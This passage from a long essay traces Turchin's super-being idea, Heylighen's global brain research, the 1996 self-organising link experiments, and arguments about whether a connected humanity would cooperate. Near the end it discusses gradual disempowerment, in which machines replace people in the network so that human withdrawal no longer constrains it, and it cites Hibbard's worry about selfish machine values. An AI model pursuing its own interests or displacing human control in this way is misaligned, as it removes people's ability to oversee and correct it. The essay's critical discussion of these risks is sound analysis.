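Turchin regarded humanity as a single "super-being" whose body consists of everyone's bodies plus the things people have made, and whose brain is science. In the last chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, he forecast that people will eventually exchange information directly between their nervous systems. The joined network would need a higher system of control. He asked whether each person would experience this control as something alien, or whether the separate minds would merge into one consciousness that, like humanity, need not die. He thought the merger more probable and more attractive.

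This hope seems odd given Turchin's record as a dissident. In 1968 he signed letters against the Soviet crackdown on dissidents and wrote an attack on what remained of Stalinism, *The Inertia of Fear*, which circulated underground. When the Soviet press attacked the physicist Andrei Sakharov in 1973, Turchin defended him, and his institute demoted and then dismissed him. In July 1974 Sakharov appealed to the world's scientists on Turchin's behalf, as the underground bulletin Chronicle of Current Events recorded. Turchin chaired the Moscow chapter of Amnesty International, and the police searched his flat. A leading Soviet publisher had accepted *The Phenomenon of Science* and its reviewers had praised it, but Turchin's politics prevented its publication, so the book first appeared in New York. The Soviet Union expelled him and his family in 1977, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Biographical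 Notes on Valentin Turchin*, and he then taught computer science at the City University of New York.

He himself warned that a vulgar version of his view could lead to a totalitarian state of the fascist type. He argued that such a state is strong because it satisfies people's need to belong to something larger. But in his view it does so by flattening the differences between people and forbidding them to think about certain things, which destroys the creativity that drives human evolution. He called totalitarianism "the abortion of social integration" and thought it was bound to decay. He thought pure individualism was no better, because it leaves life without a higher meaning and so drives people back towards totalitarianism.

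Turchin wanted an alternative built on freedom. An animal lives because its cells still process food and divide. He argued that the equivalent function in a person is the free creative act, so a healthy super-being would have to protect it. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 fits his prediction of decay, though one case with many other causes proves little. The comparison with cells supports him less well. As he had written himself, cells that join a body specialise and lose abilities. Many also die on signal for the good of the whole, so a citizen might reasonably want to leave a state that treated people the same way.

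Turchin wrote of a "super-being" but had doubts about the future. He worried that people might be unsuitable material for integration, and that humanity might already be in an evolutionary blind alley. He also feared a perfectly stable society whose members felt perfectly happy, as in the novels of Zamyatin and Aldous Huxley, because rulers who understood the brain could manipulate what people want. As a safeguard, he wanted guarantees that no level of control would become permanently the highest, and he advised keeping as many alternatives open as possible so that humanity could go back. Wiener wanted a handle in the car for much the same reason, but his handle was for a passenger to use, while Turchin relied on the possibility of adding another level of control above the existing ones.

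The forecast became harsher in 1989 with *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, an early statement of the Principia Cybernetica Project, which Turchin and Joslyn were then starting. It predicts several "human super-beings" rather than one, and expects only a small part of humanity to join. Turchin and Joslyn insist that joining must be voluntary. They expect everyone else to carry on as "human plankton", unable to compete with the integrated part, which will ultimately control the universe. The manifesto does not explain how people who decline could protect themselves from those who join, and without that protection the freedom to decline means little.

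### Does a new level serve its parts?

The definition of a metasystem transition (MST) does not require that the parts benefit. Turchin and Joslyn call the formation of an army from conscripts "a typical MST". The army fits the definition because it takes in many similar units, trains them and controls their behaviour through a new hierarchy. Yet conscripts haven't chosen to join, and their commanders may send some of them to die. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem Transitions in Biology* says that control changes the components "in order to increase the performance of the entire system".

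An ant colony is a stranger case because no ant gives the orders. Turchin accepted it as a metasystem but called it a dead end, because joining ants together does not bring their brains into contact and creates nothing new. That may explain why ants have not developed science, but it has little to do with whether the arrangement is good for an ant. Most workers never breed, and they will die defending the nest. The colony needs living workers, just as an army needs living soldiers, but it can still sacrifice any particular one.

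Firms look better, because employees accept a manager's control and usually gain by it. They produce more together than they would alone and receive part of the proceeds as wages. But they get that share because they can resign, bargain, or go to court. Without those powers, as in a company town that holds its workers by debt, workers lose most of the benefit even though the firm has as many levels of control as before. *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995) examines how far Turchin's concept applies to societies and what obstacles stand in the way.

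So a new level may serve its parts, but only if something else makes it do so. The two traditions parted over this. Wiener's successors kept the premise about the controller's goal, while Turchin's kept the premise about the growth of levels. The timer on the thermostat adds a level of control, but it will keep heating the house every evening after the owner has moved away, so the premise about levels can't replace the one about goals.

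Turchin's answer was that a super-being depends on its members' creativity, so it has its own reason to leave them free rather than crush them. This is his best argument, but it assumes that creativity will always have to come from people. He expected machines to take over only work that had become routine, while people moved up to whatever was still creative, and he held that nothing a computer does within an existing system of control counts as creation. If machines can also create, a super-being could get all the new ideas it needs without leaving anyone free.

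## The global brain as a research programme, and how the web turned out

No technology of the 1970s could join people's nervous systems as Turchin had forecast, but in the early 1990s the World Wide Web gave his followers something to work on. Heylighen had joined Turchin and Joslyn's Principia Cybernetica Project in 1990, and the group wanted to write its philosophy as a network of linked texts. In *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021), a conversation with the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, Heylighen recalls that the group was thinking of building prototypes when he came across Tim Berners-Lee's Web almost by chance. The group's website dates from 1993. Links between pages reminded Heylighen of associations between ideas, and he concluded that the Web might become the brain of Turchin's super-being.

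### From metaphor to research group

Other writers had already compared society to a brain or a body. Russell, a physicist by training with an interest in Eastern religions, put more faith in meditation than in computers. The American biologist Gregory Stock called the growing whole "Metaman" in a 1993 book of that name, and compared the spread of railways and telephone lines to the growth of arteries and nerves. In France, the systems theorist Joël de Rosnay independently developed an idea close to Turchin's super-being and called it the "cybiont".

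Heylighen, in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, complained that none of the proposals he had read made clear how such a network would learn, think or solve problems. He and his doctoral student Johan Bollen tried to explain this in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996) by applying Turchin's ladder to the Web. They argued that the Web was then only a memory. It would learn once its links adapted to use, and it would think once software could combine pages that nobody had linked. On the last rung, it would invent its own concepts.

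In the same year Heylighen and Goertzel brought most of the active researchers together in the Global Brain Group, which communicated through a mailing list. The group's first workshop, in Brussels in July 2001, had room for thirty people. One aim listed in the announcement, *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (2001), was to reach a consensus on what "the Global Brain" meant, which suggests that the idea was still loose after five years of discussion. Another was to prepare a much larger conference in Silicon Valley for the following summer.

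Some of the talks were hopeful on little evidence. Craig Kaplan reported that a system that pooled people's stock picks had beaten the NASDAQ index by 12.4 per cent over eleven trading days. But two of the abstracts that the Global Brain Institute keeps online challenged the group's expectations. In one, Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University argued that the internet as a whole could not become a brain, however sophisticated its interactions. He reasoned that brains evolved because they helped whole animals survive in competition with other animals, but there is only one internet, so selection cannot act on it as a whole. Parts of it might evolve brains, he argued, if they could copy themselves and compete.

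Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin compared the global brain with mammal brains. In mammals from mice to whales, the number of connections per neuron rises with the number of neurons, so a signal needs only about 2.6 steps on average to get from one neuron to another. People can't keep adding connections in this way, since they can follow only one or two conversations at a time and know perhaps 200 people well. Hibbard inferred that if the global brain kept growing, machines would have to become its largest nodes, and its values would then depend heavily on the machines' values. He wanted designers to give the machines values that promoted human happiness and no interests of their own. He also expected companies and governments to have motives for building selfish machines, which he called very dangerous to humanity. The programme of the first global brain workshop thus included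 both this concern about machines' goals and Goertzel's plan to seed a superhuman digital intelligence.

A donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation later made the Global Brain Institute possible, according to *global brain and the future information society*, a page by CLEA, Heylighen's research centre in Brussels. CLEA also organised a conference on the global brain in Vienna in 2015. By 2019, however, Heylighen was describing the Principia Cybernetica Project on his home page as "essentially dormant" after Turchin's death.

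### Ten billion people, ten billion neurons

Russell's match between the numbers of neurons and people was part of a broader argument, which *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (Mayer-Kress and Barczys, 1995) reports in more detail than most accounts. Russell had noticed that new levels of organisation seemed to appear when about ten billion units became tightly but flexibly connected. His other example was a simple bacterium, which has about ten billion atoms.

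Heylighen's objection that the brain has far more than ten billion neurons does not strictly apply to Russell, who counted only the cortex, where recent estimates are around sixteen billion. A worse problem is that both of Russell's figures depend on what he left out. For the bacterium he excluded water, which in *E. coli* comes to some forty billion molecules, and for the brain he excluded everything below the cortex. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, yet the rare people born without one can still think. Someone who can choose what to count after seeing the answer will find ten billion in many places. Medawar had caught Teilhard doing much the same with the lineages that grew bigger brains.

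Mayer-Kress and Barczys added computers to Russell's network as active processors, along with further conditions such as enough activity and enough connections of "the right kind". They didn't say how much was enough, which makes the prediction hard to refute. They also expected the emerging brain to show brief bursts of synchronised activity, as a rabbit's brain does when it smells something, but conceded that it was unclear what synchrony would mean on the internet. They were more specific in a footnote, where they extrapolated from the growth in internet users at the start of 1994, about 90 per cent a year, and concluded that every human being would be online by 2001. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that about six billion people, roughly three-quarters of humanity, were online in 2025.

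Mayer-Kress and Barczys intended to apply their approach to the war in Bosnia. Older models of conflict treated countries and armies as units, so they were little use in a war of militias, partisans and gangs. Mayer-Kress and Barczys proposed to simulate 18.2 million individual Bosnians, Serbs and Croats, each making decisions by simplified rules, and to keep the model up to date with news and polls taken over the network. Diplomats could then see which measures might calm a region or trigger violence there. They had only a small pilot, which included a model of an arms race among three nations. The proposal is typical of what people hoped the network would do about war, though it assumed that those in charge lacked only a good enough forecast.

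### How the learning web learns

In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) wanted the Web's links to improve by themselves as people browsed. People added links by hand, often badly, and nothing corrected them. Bollen and Heylighen took their idea from neuroscience, where Hebb's rule is roughly that a connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active close together in time. Every link in their network had a strength, which three rules adjusted.

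1. Frequency. When a reader goes from page A to page B, the link from A to B gains 1.
2. Transitivity. When the reader goes on from B to C, a direct link from A to C gains 0.5, even if nobody could see that link before.
3. Symmetry. When a reader goes from A to B, the reverse link from B to A gains 0.3.

Suppose the pages are about bread, yeast and beer, and all the links between them start at zero. Ten readers go from bread to yeast and then to beer.

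| Link | Rule | Credit per reader | Strength after ten readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread to yeast | Frequency | 1 | 10 |
| Yeast to beer | Frequency | 1 | 10 |
| Bread to beer | Transitivity | 0.5 | 5 |
| Yeast to bread | Symmetry | 0.3 | 3 |
| Beer to yeast | Symmetry | 0.3 | 3 |

The bread page now has a direct link to beer that no author added. If an eleventh reader follows it, its score rises to 6 points. If that reader then goes on to hops, the link from bread to hops gains half a point. A long path that enough people follow can therefore shrink to a single step.

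Transitivity and symmetry introduce new links, and frequency determines which of them last. Some of the new links are poor. If a reader goes from "cat" to "mouse" to "cheese", "cat" gains a link to "cheese", but few people will choose it, and it will sink down the list as better links gain points. Bollen and Heylighen admitted that the values 0.5 and 0.3 were largely arbitrary, but they wanted to balance trying new links with keeping good ones.

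### The word experiments

To test the rules, they built a small web out of the 150 most frequent nouns in a standard collection of English texts. Each noun was a page, and the links between pages started with small random strengths. A visitor landed on a random word, saw the ten words with the strongest links to it, and clicked the one that seemed most closely associated. The program updated the strengths at once and showed the next word. Visitors who disliked all ten could ask for ten more.

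The researchers advertised on newsgroups and mailing lists and ran the experiment twice, the second time with the symmetry rule added. More than 600 people took part each time and made about ten jumps each. (The paper's abstract speaks of several thousand participants, but 600 people making ten jumps matches the 6,000 or so selections it reports for each run.)

The networks organised themselves quickly, although the program had no information about what any word meant. At the start, the strongest links from "mind" were to "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After 600 selections across the whole network, they were to "thought", "idea", "research" and "problem". By about 2,500 selections, most words had links to large groups of related words, and the changes then slowed. In the second run, the words fell into nine clusters, which the researchers labelled with names such as "Time", "Space"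 and "Control". The "Control" cluster contained "authority", "control", "power" and "influence".

The two runs began three months apart, with different random link strengths, and their clusters overlapped by 76 per cent. People tend to click what they see first, so a link that rises early gets more clicks and rises further, which could have preserved accidents of the starting values in the final network. The overlap suggests this mostly didn't happen. Bollen and Heylighen thought the steady supply of new links had prevented it, and in the second run at least six of the twenty strongest links had gained points from transitivity and symmetry before people began choosing them. But the researchers also found what they called an attractor effect. In the first run, almost every path ended up in one crowded cluster, and words outside it got too few visitors for their links to develop, although symmetry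 helped by creating links out of the cluster.

Heylighen also used the network to guess words, as in a television game where one player gives clue words and a partner guesses the target. He let activation spread from the clues along the learned links and picked the word that received the most. For example, "control" and "society" together led to "government". He judged that, within its 150 words, the network played about as well as a person.

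This result supports the limited claim that simple local rules can extract which words a crowd of people associate with each other. But word association has no wrong answers, and the visitors all had the same instructions and could not make money by promoting a particular word. On the open Web, people also have to decide whether a page is true, and many people who write pages want clicks for their own reasons.

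Bollen and Heylighen anticipated part of this. They knew that a promising link might lead to a useless page, so they suggested crediting the link only if the reader stayed long enough. They called this less obtrusive than asking readers for a rating, but perhaps less reliable. Large platforms later adopted similar measures. YouTube, for example, began to favour videos by watch time in 2012. Time spent is a poor measure of usefulness, since people also linger over things that frighten or enrage them. Wiener had warned about this kind of error, in which a machine is given an imitation of the intended purpose.

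They also answered the objection that such a system would only reinforce conventional opinions. They argued that people with a special interest would move between specialised or controversial pages of the same kind instead of jumping to the mainstream, and so strengthen the links between those pages. This helps readers interested in beetles, but it is also how readers get from one page arguing that vaccines are a plot to the next without meeting a rebuttal.

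### Stigmergy and Wikipedia

Heylighen later put more emphasis on stigmergy, a form of coordination in which an agent's action leaves a trace in a shared medium that prompts further action by the same agent or others. The term comes from the study of termites. A termite drops a bit of mud containing a scent, which attracts other termites to drop their mud in the same place. Together they build a tall mound, although no termite has a plan of it.

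Wikipedia is Heylighen's main human example. One person writes two sentences about a village, another notices that they don't mention the church and adds it, and a third corrects the date. They don't need to know each other or agree on a division of labour, because each can see from the article what is missing. The English edition had over three million articles by 2010 and passed seven million in 2025. Wells had imagined a large paid staff of editors, but volunteers did most of the work. This counts in favour of the self-organising version of the world brain, although Wikipedia also has administrators who can lock pages and block vandals.

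But stigmergy works just as well for rumours. A post on a social network is also a trace in a shared medium, and it prompts others to repeat or embellish it. A Wikipedia reader who spots a false sentence can remove it for everybody, whereas a reader on a social network can only reply, which leaves the original in place and may bring it to more people's attention. Heylighen and Wilson discuss both kinds of site, and Heylighen says in that discussion that public, untargeted communication is better in some respects and worse in others.

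### Forecasts and outcomes

Heylighen and Bollen's technical forecasts from 1996 have largely proved accurate. They expected nearly all human knowledge to be on the Web within years, wireless devices to keep people constantly connected, and software to learn its users' interests. Their favourite example was a dog owner who wonders why the dog keeps licking the mirror but cannot find the right keywords. Chatbots now routinely handle vague questions like that, using associations that a language model has learned from a vast amount of text and stores internally. Heylighen and Bollen wanted to store such associations in the links between pages.

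Their economic predictions held up much less well. They argued that knowledge, unlike land, loses nothing when people share it, so nobody would gain by holding it back unless it gave access to something scarce. But attention turned out to be scarce, and companies now give away the service and sell advertisers access to the user. As a result, the software that learns from people's clicks mostly serves a commercial goal that the users did not choose.

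Wells had hoped that a common store of knowledge would dissolve conflict. Heylighen and Bollen, who were more cautious, thought a super-brain might encourage shared ideologies across borders and even a universal ethical system, but that the obstacles were huge and prediction seemed impossible. The hope also had a statistical version. Goertzel described the idea behind Heylighen's experiments as adding together everyone's opinions, so that bad ones cancel out and true ones reinforce each other. This works when people's errors are independent. If a thousand people guess the weight of an ox, they will err in both directions, and their average may be very good. If they all hear the loudest person's guess first, their errors will lean the same way and averaging won't remove them.

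On the internet, people hear the loudest voices first. In *The Spread of True and False News Online*, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) traced about 126,000 stories that some three million people tweeted between 2006 and 2017. People were 70 per cent more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The pattern held after the researchers removed automated accounts. These results count against the idea that falsehoods cancel out when everyone can speak. They don't show that most of what people read is false, because the researchers could study only stories that fact-checking organisations had investigated, which leaves out most ordinary news.

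It is harder to say whether the design of the feeds is to blame. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes barely changed. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*. In their seven-week experiment, turning the algorithm on shifted some political opinions to the right, but turning it off didn't shift them back. The algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off.

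Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed the content more directly in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. For ten days during the 2024 American campaign, they moved hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 users of X. Those who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect was small and the experiment was short. All three studies took place in one polarised country, and none could test what would happen if everybody's feed changed at once, which is what a theory of the global brain is about.

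Counts of wars are even weaker evidence about causes. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since 1946. Yet its count had fallen from around fifty in the early 1990s to around thirty in 2010, while the Web was spreading to some two billion people, so the choice of dates can make the Web look like a cause of either peace or war. The figures do contradict the simplest form of Wells's forecast, since the encyclopaedia exists and is free, and people with access to it still go to war. They don't show how many wars there would have been without it, and they don't test Heylighen and Bollen's algorithm, which the Web as a whole never adopted in the open form they proposed.

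### How Heylighen changed his mind

In *Noospheric Consciousness*, Beigi and Heylighen (2021) split the global brain into two levels. They compare the stored contents of the Web to a subconscious, and reserve "noosphere" for the ideas that people are actively sharing and debating. In their example, the world was consciously attending to COVID-19 that year but not to tuberculosis, although anyone could look up either.

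They no longer assume that circulation improves ideas. Ideas that support one another can settle into a stable pattern. That pattern may be open, as in science, where new observations keep changing it, or closed, as in a cult or the official ideology of the Soviet Union, where people filter out whatever doesn't fit. A related paper, *Collective Consciousness Supported by the Web* (2021), calls the second kind a "closed, toxic form" of collective consciousness and gives conspiracy theories as its example. This is a concession, because self-organisation was supposed to produce a wiser whole and now also explains how that whole can become stupid. It also makes the theory harder to test, because somebody has to say beforehand which conditions lead to science and which lead to a cult.

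Heylighen remains hopeful. When Wilson told him in 2021 that global cooperation mostly did not exist yet, Heylighen replied that a "bad news bias" hides the problems people do solve. He pointed to international science and to United Nations reports in which nearly every measure of human development improved each year, but the UN's human development index fell in both 2020 and 2021. He also said that bottom-up processes often need some steering from above, provided that governments treat their policies as experiments.

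*The Third Story of the Universe* (Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal, 2024), a later working paper, accepts that false and emotional information spreads more easily, and describes a climate of "anxiety, pessimism and despair". As a remedy, it proposes a shared story about evolution to give people the meaning that religion used to provide and that science alone does not. In 1996 Heylighen thought a better network might help shared beliefs develop. He now wants to spread the beliefs first, partly to repair the damage the network has done, an approach closer to Wells's than to that of his own algorithm.

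## Why a connected humanity was expected to cooperate

Long before he wanted to spread a shared story, Heylighen thought he had scientific reasons to expect a connected humanity to cooperate. He took most of them from evolutionary biology and a few writers on the history of society. He never listed them, but the argument in his papers runs roughly as follows.

1. Evolution has repeatedly joined competitors into cooperative wholes, such as bodies and ant colonies.
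2. Groups can keep free riders in check. (A free rider takes the benefits of cooperation without paying its costs.)
3. Sharing knowledge costs the giver nothing, so everyone gains.
4. A whole made of people will look after people.
5. People will remain indispensable parts of it.

If all these claims are true, a better-connected humanity will come to act as one, and people will be better off for it. The claims about evolution, free riders and knowledge support only the conclusion that a cooperative whole will form. Whether its members will like it depends on the other two claims.

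### Competitors that became parts

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry traced a series of steps that made life more complex. Single cells gave rise to animals, plants and fungi, solitary insects to colonies, and primate groups to human societies with language. After many of these steps, things that had once reproduced alone could reproduce only as part of something larger, so the premise is historically true.

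The evolution of multicellular life is weaker support for a forecast that a connected humanity will cooperate. Heylighen himself says the consensus among biologists is that such transitions are "rare and difficult to achieve". He and the American psychologist Donald Campbell cite a count by the biologist Leo Buss. Of 23 groups of protists, which are mostly single-celled, 17 have some multicellular members, but only three lineages, the plants, the fungi and the animals, produced more than a handful of species whose cells do different jobs.

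Cooperation is difficult between similar organisms because they need the same resources. Heylighen and Campbell use the example of trees in a forest. If all the trees stayed short, each would get as much sunlight as it does now, need less wood, and be safer in a storm. But a short tree among tall ones gets no light, so they all grow tall. An alga and a fungus can live together as a lichen because each makes something the other can't. People are more like the trees, because they have much the same needs as one another.

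Bodies and insect colonies avoided this by nearly eliminating competition inside the group. The cells of a body carry almost identical genes, and most of them have no descendants outside it. Among ants and bees, a worker would often gain by laying her own eggs, but she also gains by stopping her sisters from doing so, and workers do eat one another's eggs. Humans aren't clones, and we don't leave all the breeding to a queen. Heylighen and Campbell therefore call the human being a "profoundly ambivalent social animal" and reject Turchin's view of society as a superorganism. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) used the term again, but mainly as a useful way to model society.

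### Two groups, and then one

Cooperators can become a larger share of the whole population even when free riders, who benefit without contributing, leave more offspring within every group. Many hopes for social evolution depend on this. Suppose there are two groups of 100. Each free rider leaves 1 offspring plus 2 times the share of cooperators in its group, and each cooperator leaves 0.3 fewer than that. Offspring behave like their parents.

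| | Group A | Group B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per free rider | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.3 | 1.1 | |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 184 of 236 (78.0%) | 22 of 134 (16.4%) | 206 of 370 (55.7%) |

Free riders did better in both groups, but the cooperators' share of the whole population rose because group A, where most of the cooperators lived, more than doubled in size while group B grew by only a third.

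The gain doesn't last. If the two groups carry on separately under the same rules, the overall share of cooperators peaks at about 66 per cent after four generations. By then more than nine in ten of the population belong to group A, so A's faster growth can hardly raise the overall share any further, while free riders keep spreading inside A. Cooperators fall below half of the population in the eleventh generation and go on falling. The decline stops only if new groups with different shares of cooperators keep forming, for instance because cooperators leave to live together, or because successful groups split and replace failed ones. Shuffling everybody into groups with the same mixture won't help, since no group would then outgrow another.

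If all 200 are in one group from the start, half of the group cooperates, so free riders leave 2.0 offspring each and cooperators leave 1.7. The total is still 370, but only 170 of them, or 45.9 per cent, are cooperators, because uniting the groups has removed the one thing that favoured cooperators.

A united planet would have no rivals to compete with, much as Bruce Edmonds had said of the single internet. Heylighen and Campbell call a level at which whole systems survive or fail a "node of selection". They can find one for firms, city-states and nations but no obvious one for the world, so they doubt Turchin's prediction that nations will inevitably organise under one government. Competition between groups, they argue, also produces loyalty inside a group and hostility to outsiders, which they call "clique selfishness". When Campbell and a colleague surveyed theories of conflict between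 groups, they most often found the principle that an outside threat creates solidarity within a group, a source of solidarity that a world with no outsiders would lack.

David Sloan Wilson pressed the same point in his 2021 conversation with Heylighen. He said many systems in nature are stable without being good for their members, such as monkey troops ruled by bullies. He thought a system becomes well adapted as a whole only if there is selection among whole systems, and he called the idea that self-interest alone is enough "profoundly untrue". Heylighen replied that selection need not kill anything. Belgium, for example, can drop a failed policy by electing a different government, and the country survives.

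That is a fair answer to the arithmetic, which assumes that individuals never change their behaviour and groups never change their rules. One planet can try many policies, but somebody then has to judge each policy by its effect on the whole planet and choose accordingly. Wilson was asking for this kind of deliberate choice, which is very different from cooperation that arises by itself as connections multiply.

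### Keeping free riders in check

Heylighen and Campbell's main remedy for free riding was conformity. They relied on a mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in which a learner often does better by adopting whatever most people around him believe. Suppose each newcomer to a group asks three members at random and does what most of them do. In a group where 80 per cent cooperate, about 90 per cent of newcomers would cooperate, while in a group where 20 per cent cooperate, only about 10 per cent would. Copying can therefore make up for what cooperators lose to free riders, and a lone free rider also faces everyone else's disapproval. Copying also keeps groups different from one another, so that the more cooperative ones can outcompete the others.

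The same figures show the problem with this remedy. Copying the majority protects whatever the majority already does, which in the second group is free riding. Heylighen and Campbell recognized this and described factory workers in both the Soviet Union and the United States who knew which of their workmates did sloppy work and covered up for them out of loyalty. The group enforced its norm, and this harmed the factory. Heylighen and Campbell thought the Japanese practice might work better, in which the whole work team was rewarded or fined depending on whether its products were faulty.

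Conformity also works best among people who see each other. For larger societies, Heylighen and Campbell discuss three other controls, each with gaps. Religious or moral belief restrains people even when nobody is watching, but beliefs drift apart as they spread. Law is expensive because "you cannot put a policeman next to every citizen", and markets need law to stop people from taking goods without paying. In 1995 they could see no straightforward path to integration at the world level. Yet when Heylighen later summarised their argument in his history of the global brain, he concluded that cooperation would expand to larger and larger groups as communication spread. Better communication could spread norms faster, but he had no new reason to expect cooperative norms to spread best.

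A free rider may also avoid looking like one, and if the worst offenders have reached the top, they help decide what counts as an offence. University of Cambridge's *Evolution made us cheats, now free-riders run the world* (2025) announced a book arguing that people need to get better at spotting and exposing those who exploit cooperation.

The Australian writer John Stewart tried to show that even selfish rulers would end up protecting people, in a chapter of *Evolution's Arrow* (2000) on what he calls the evolution of management. In Heylighen's retelling, a warlord seizes a community to live off it. Rival warlords threaten him, and a poor, quarrelsome community can't support much of an army, so he has reason to put down theft, settle disputes and keep out raiders. Warlords who fail to do so lose to those who do, and over generations plunder turns into something like government.

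This is a better argument than the one from conformity, because it doesn't depend on anyone being nice. But it works only if the warlord has rivals and needs his subjects. A ruler of the whole world would have no rivals, so he could govern badly for a long time. A ruler who can pay his soldiers with oil money has much less reason to care whether the farmers thrive. According to the P2P Foundation's *Strategies for enhancing the evolution of cooperation*, Stewart himself argued in a later manifesto that the next step would require humanity's intentional participation.

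### Knowledge that nobody uses up

Heylighen and Bollen pointed out in 1996 that sharing knowledge does not diminish it. Economists call such goods non-rival, and Heylighen later argued that on the Web this property removes the temptation to free ride. Readers who contribute nothing still leave as much for everyone else. Contributors put in little more effort than they would working alone, and they may even benefit, since other people correct their work, add to it and think better of them.

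The American journalist Robert Wright made a related argument about the whole of history in *Nonzero* (2000). In a zero-sum game, such as poker, one player's winnings are another's losses, but in a non-zero-sum game the players can win or lose together. Wright argued that inventions such as writing, money and law let people play more games in which everyone can win, and with more partners. For example, a merchant with a written contract and a court to enforce it can sell on credit to a stranger, while his ancestors could trust only their relatives. Wright also argued that shared dangers such as environmental damage can push nations together, much as an enemy would. This is at least an answer to the problem of the single planet, though each nation has an incentive to leave others to deal with a shared danger.

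Wright's pattern is real, and people do gain from sharing a cure for cholera. But although givers keep the knowledge they share, sharing it often leaves them worse off. A company that publishes a cheaper way to make batteries, for example, loses its lead. Heylighen and Campbell's own theory implies that such losses matter, because selection rewards doing better than one's competitors. Some knowledge, such as how to make a nerve gas, leaves people worse off the more widely they share it. In 2007 Heylighen pointed out that technology also reduces friction for unwanted things, including weapons, drugs, infections and computer viruses.

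A positive-sum outcome can also leave some people worse off, because only the total has to grow. If a conqueror builds roads and doubles the harvest, then keeps three-quarters of it, the farmers are left with half of what they had before.

### Why the whole would need its people

In *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, Heylighen (2002) writes that he isn't afraid of the global brain escaping human control, as artificial creatures do in stories from the Golem to Frankenstein, because it is "controlled by all the people that are part of it". He argues that its intelligence comes from their actions, and that it would cease to exist if they stopped using the network.

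One of Heylighen's examples began with a route planner that the Brussels transport company had just put online in 2001. He wanted to connect such a planner to every traveller, so that vans could go wherever people were waiting and private drivers could sell their empty seats. Sensors would measure pollution, and the price of dirty journeys would rise with it. The government would tax or subsidise routes to account for harm to people who weren't travelling, such as patients in a hospital beside a noisy road. The result would be pleasant because travellers' money and residents' votes would shape the system at every point.

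In his 2007 paper, Heylighen argues that the goals of the global superorganism come from the total demand of the public, which prices signal to producers. He rejects the charge that such a system is totalitarian, arguing that it works best when its members are free and different from one another, since a crowd that thinks alike is no cleverer than one person. An ant colony, for example, finds more food if some of the ants wander off the trail.

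This reasoning has two problems. First, demand is measured in money, so a millionaire who wants a cure for baldness has more influence on medical research than a village with sleeping sickness. Second, "all the people" can't easily switch the network off. Heylighen himself says that hardly anyone would choose to drop out, because the benefits of belonging are so great, and that countries which cut themselves off fall behind. Someone who leaves alone gives up those benefits and changes almost nothing. So the safeguard would work only if nearly everybody left together, and each person would be tempted to let the others go first, which is the free-rider problem again.

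Still, as long as the network depends on people collectively, whoever runs it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. A warlord needs taxpayers, and an employer needs staff, who could resign. The hope that the whole will look after people therefore depends heavily on the claim that they will stay indispensable.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, recently defended that claim. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he told an audience at Harvard that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of human collectives, and that separating AI from people makes systems both dangerous and unproductive. Whether it makes them unproductive matters a lot, because competition will keep people in systems that work worse without them, but if removing people only makes systems more dangerous, a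 firm may still do it and leave the danger to everyone else. In chess, a small and discouraging example, a person working with a program could beat the program alone for some years after computers overtook the world champion, but the person had less to add as programs improved.

The strongest case against indispensability is in Heylighen's own 2007 paper. He describes the economy as a network of producers in which each one's output is another's input, and he points out that a buyer doesn't care how a supplier makes the product. Suppose a company gets its news through one firm that gathers it, another that prints it and a third that delivers the printout. If somebody offers the same news by email, the company drops the printer and the courier, without any hostility, because they are now slower and more expensive. He also says that machines first replaced physical work and are increasingly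 taking over intellectual work, and he counts both as progress.

Heylighen doesn't apply the rule about dropped suppliers to people in general, but nothing in it exempts them. If a machine can do both the courier's job and the journalist's, the same buyer drops the journalist too. If machines can also manage the company, invent its products and buy from other companies, the network no longer depends on people for its intelligence. A mass walkout wouldn't stop it then, because the machines would go on using it. Some AI researchers call this kind of slow loss of influence gradual disempowerment. People might keep their votes and property, which could protect them for a long time. But their safety would then depend on laws that somebody has to uphold, whereas Heylighen had expected it to follow from their place in the system. Bostrom's more general case against trusting evolution to keep what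 people value starts from a similar worry.

All of this is consistent with the claims about cooperation being true. Machines might form a cooperative whole in which they share all their knowledge and punish every free rider, but people could still be outside it.

### Return to Eden

Heylighen's most confident forecast, in *Return to Eden?* (2013), is of a global brain with four divine attributes, which he defines in practical terms. Omniscience is knowing everything needed to solve our problems, omnipresence is being available anywhere at any time, and omnipotence is being able to provide any product or service at negligible cost. Omnibenevolence is "aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number". The Eden of the title is a state of peace and abundance like the one that supposedly existed before civilisation.

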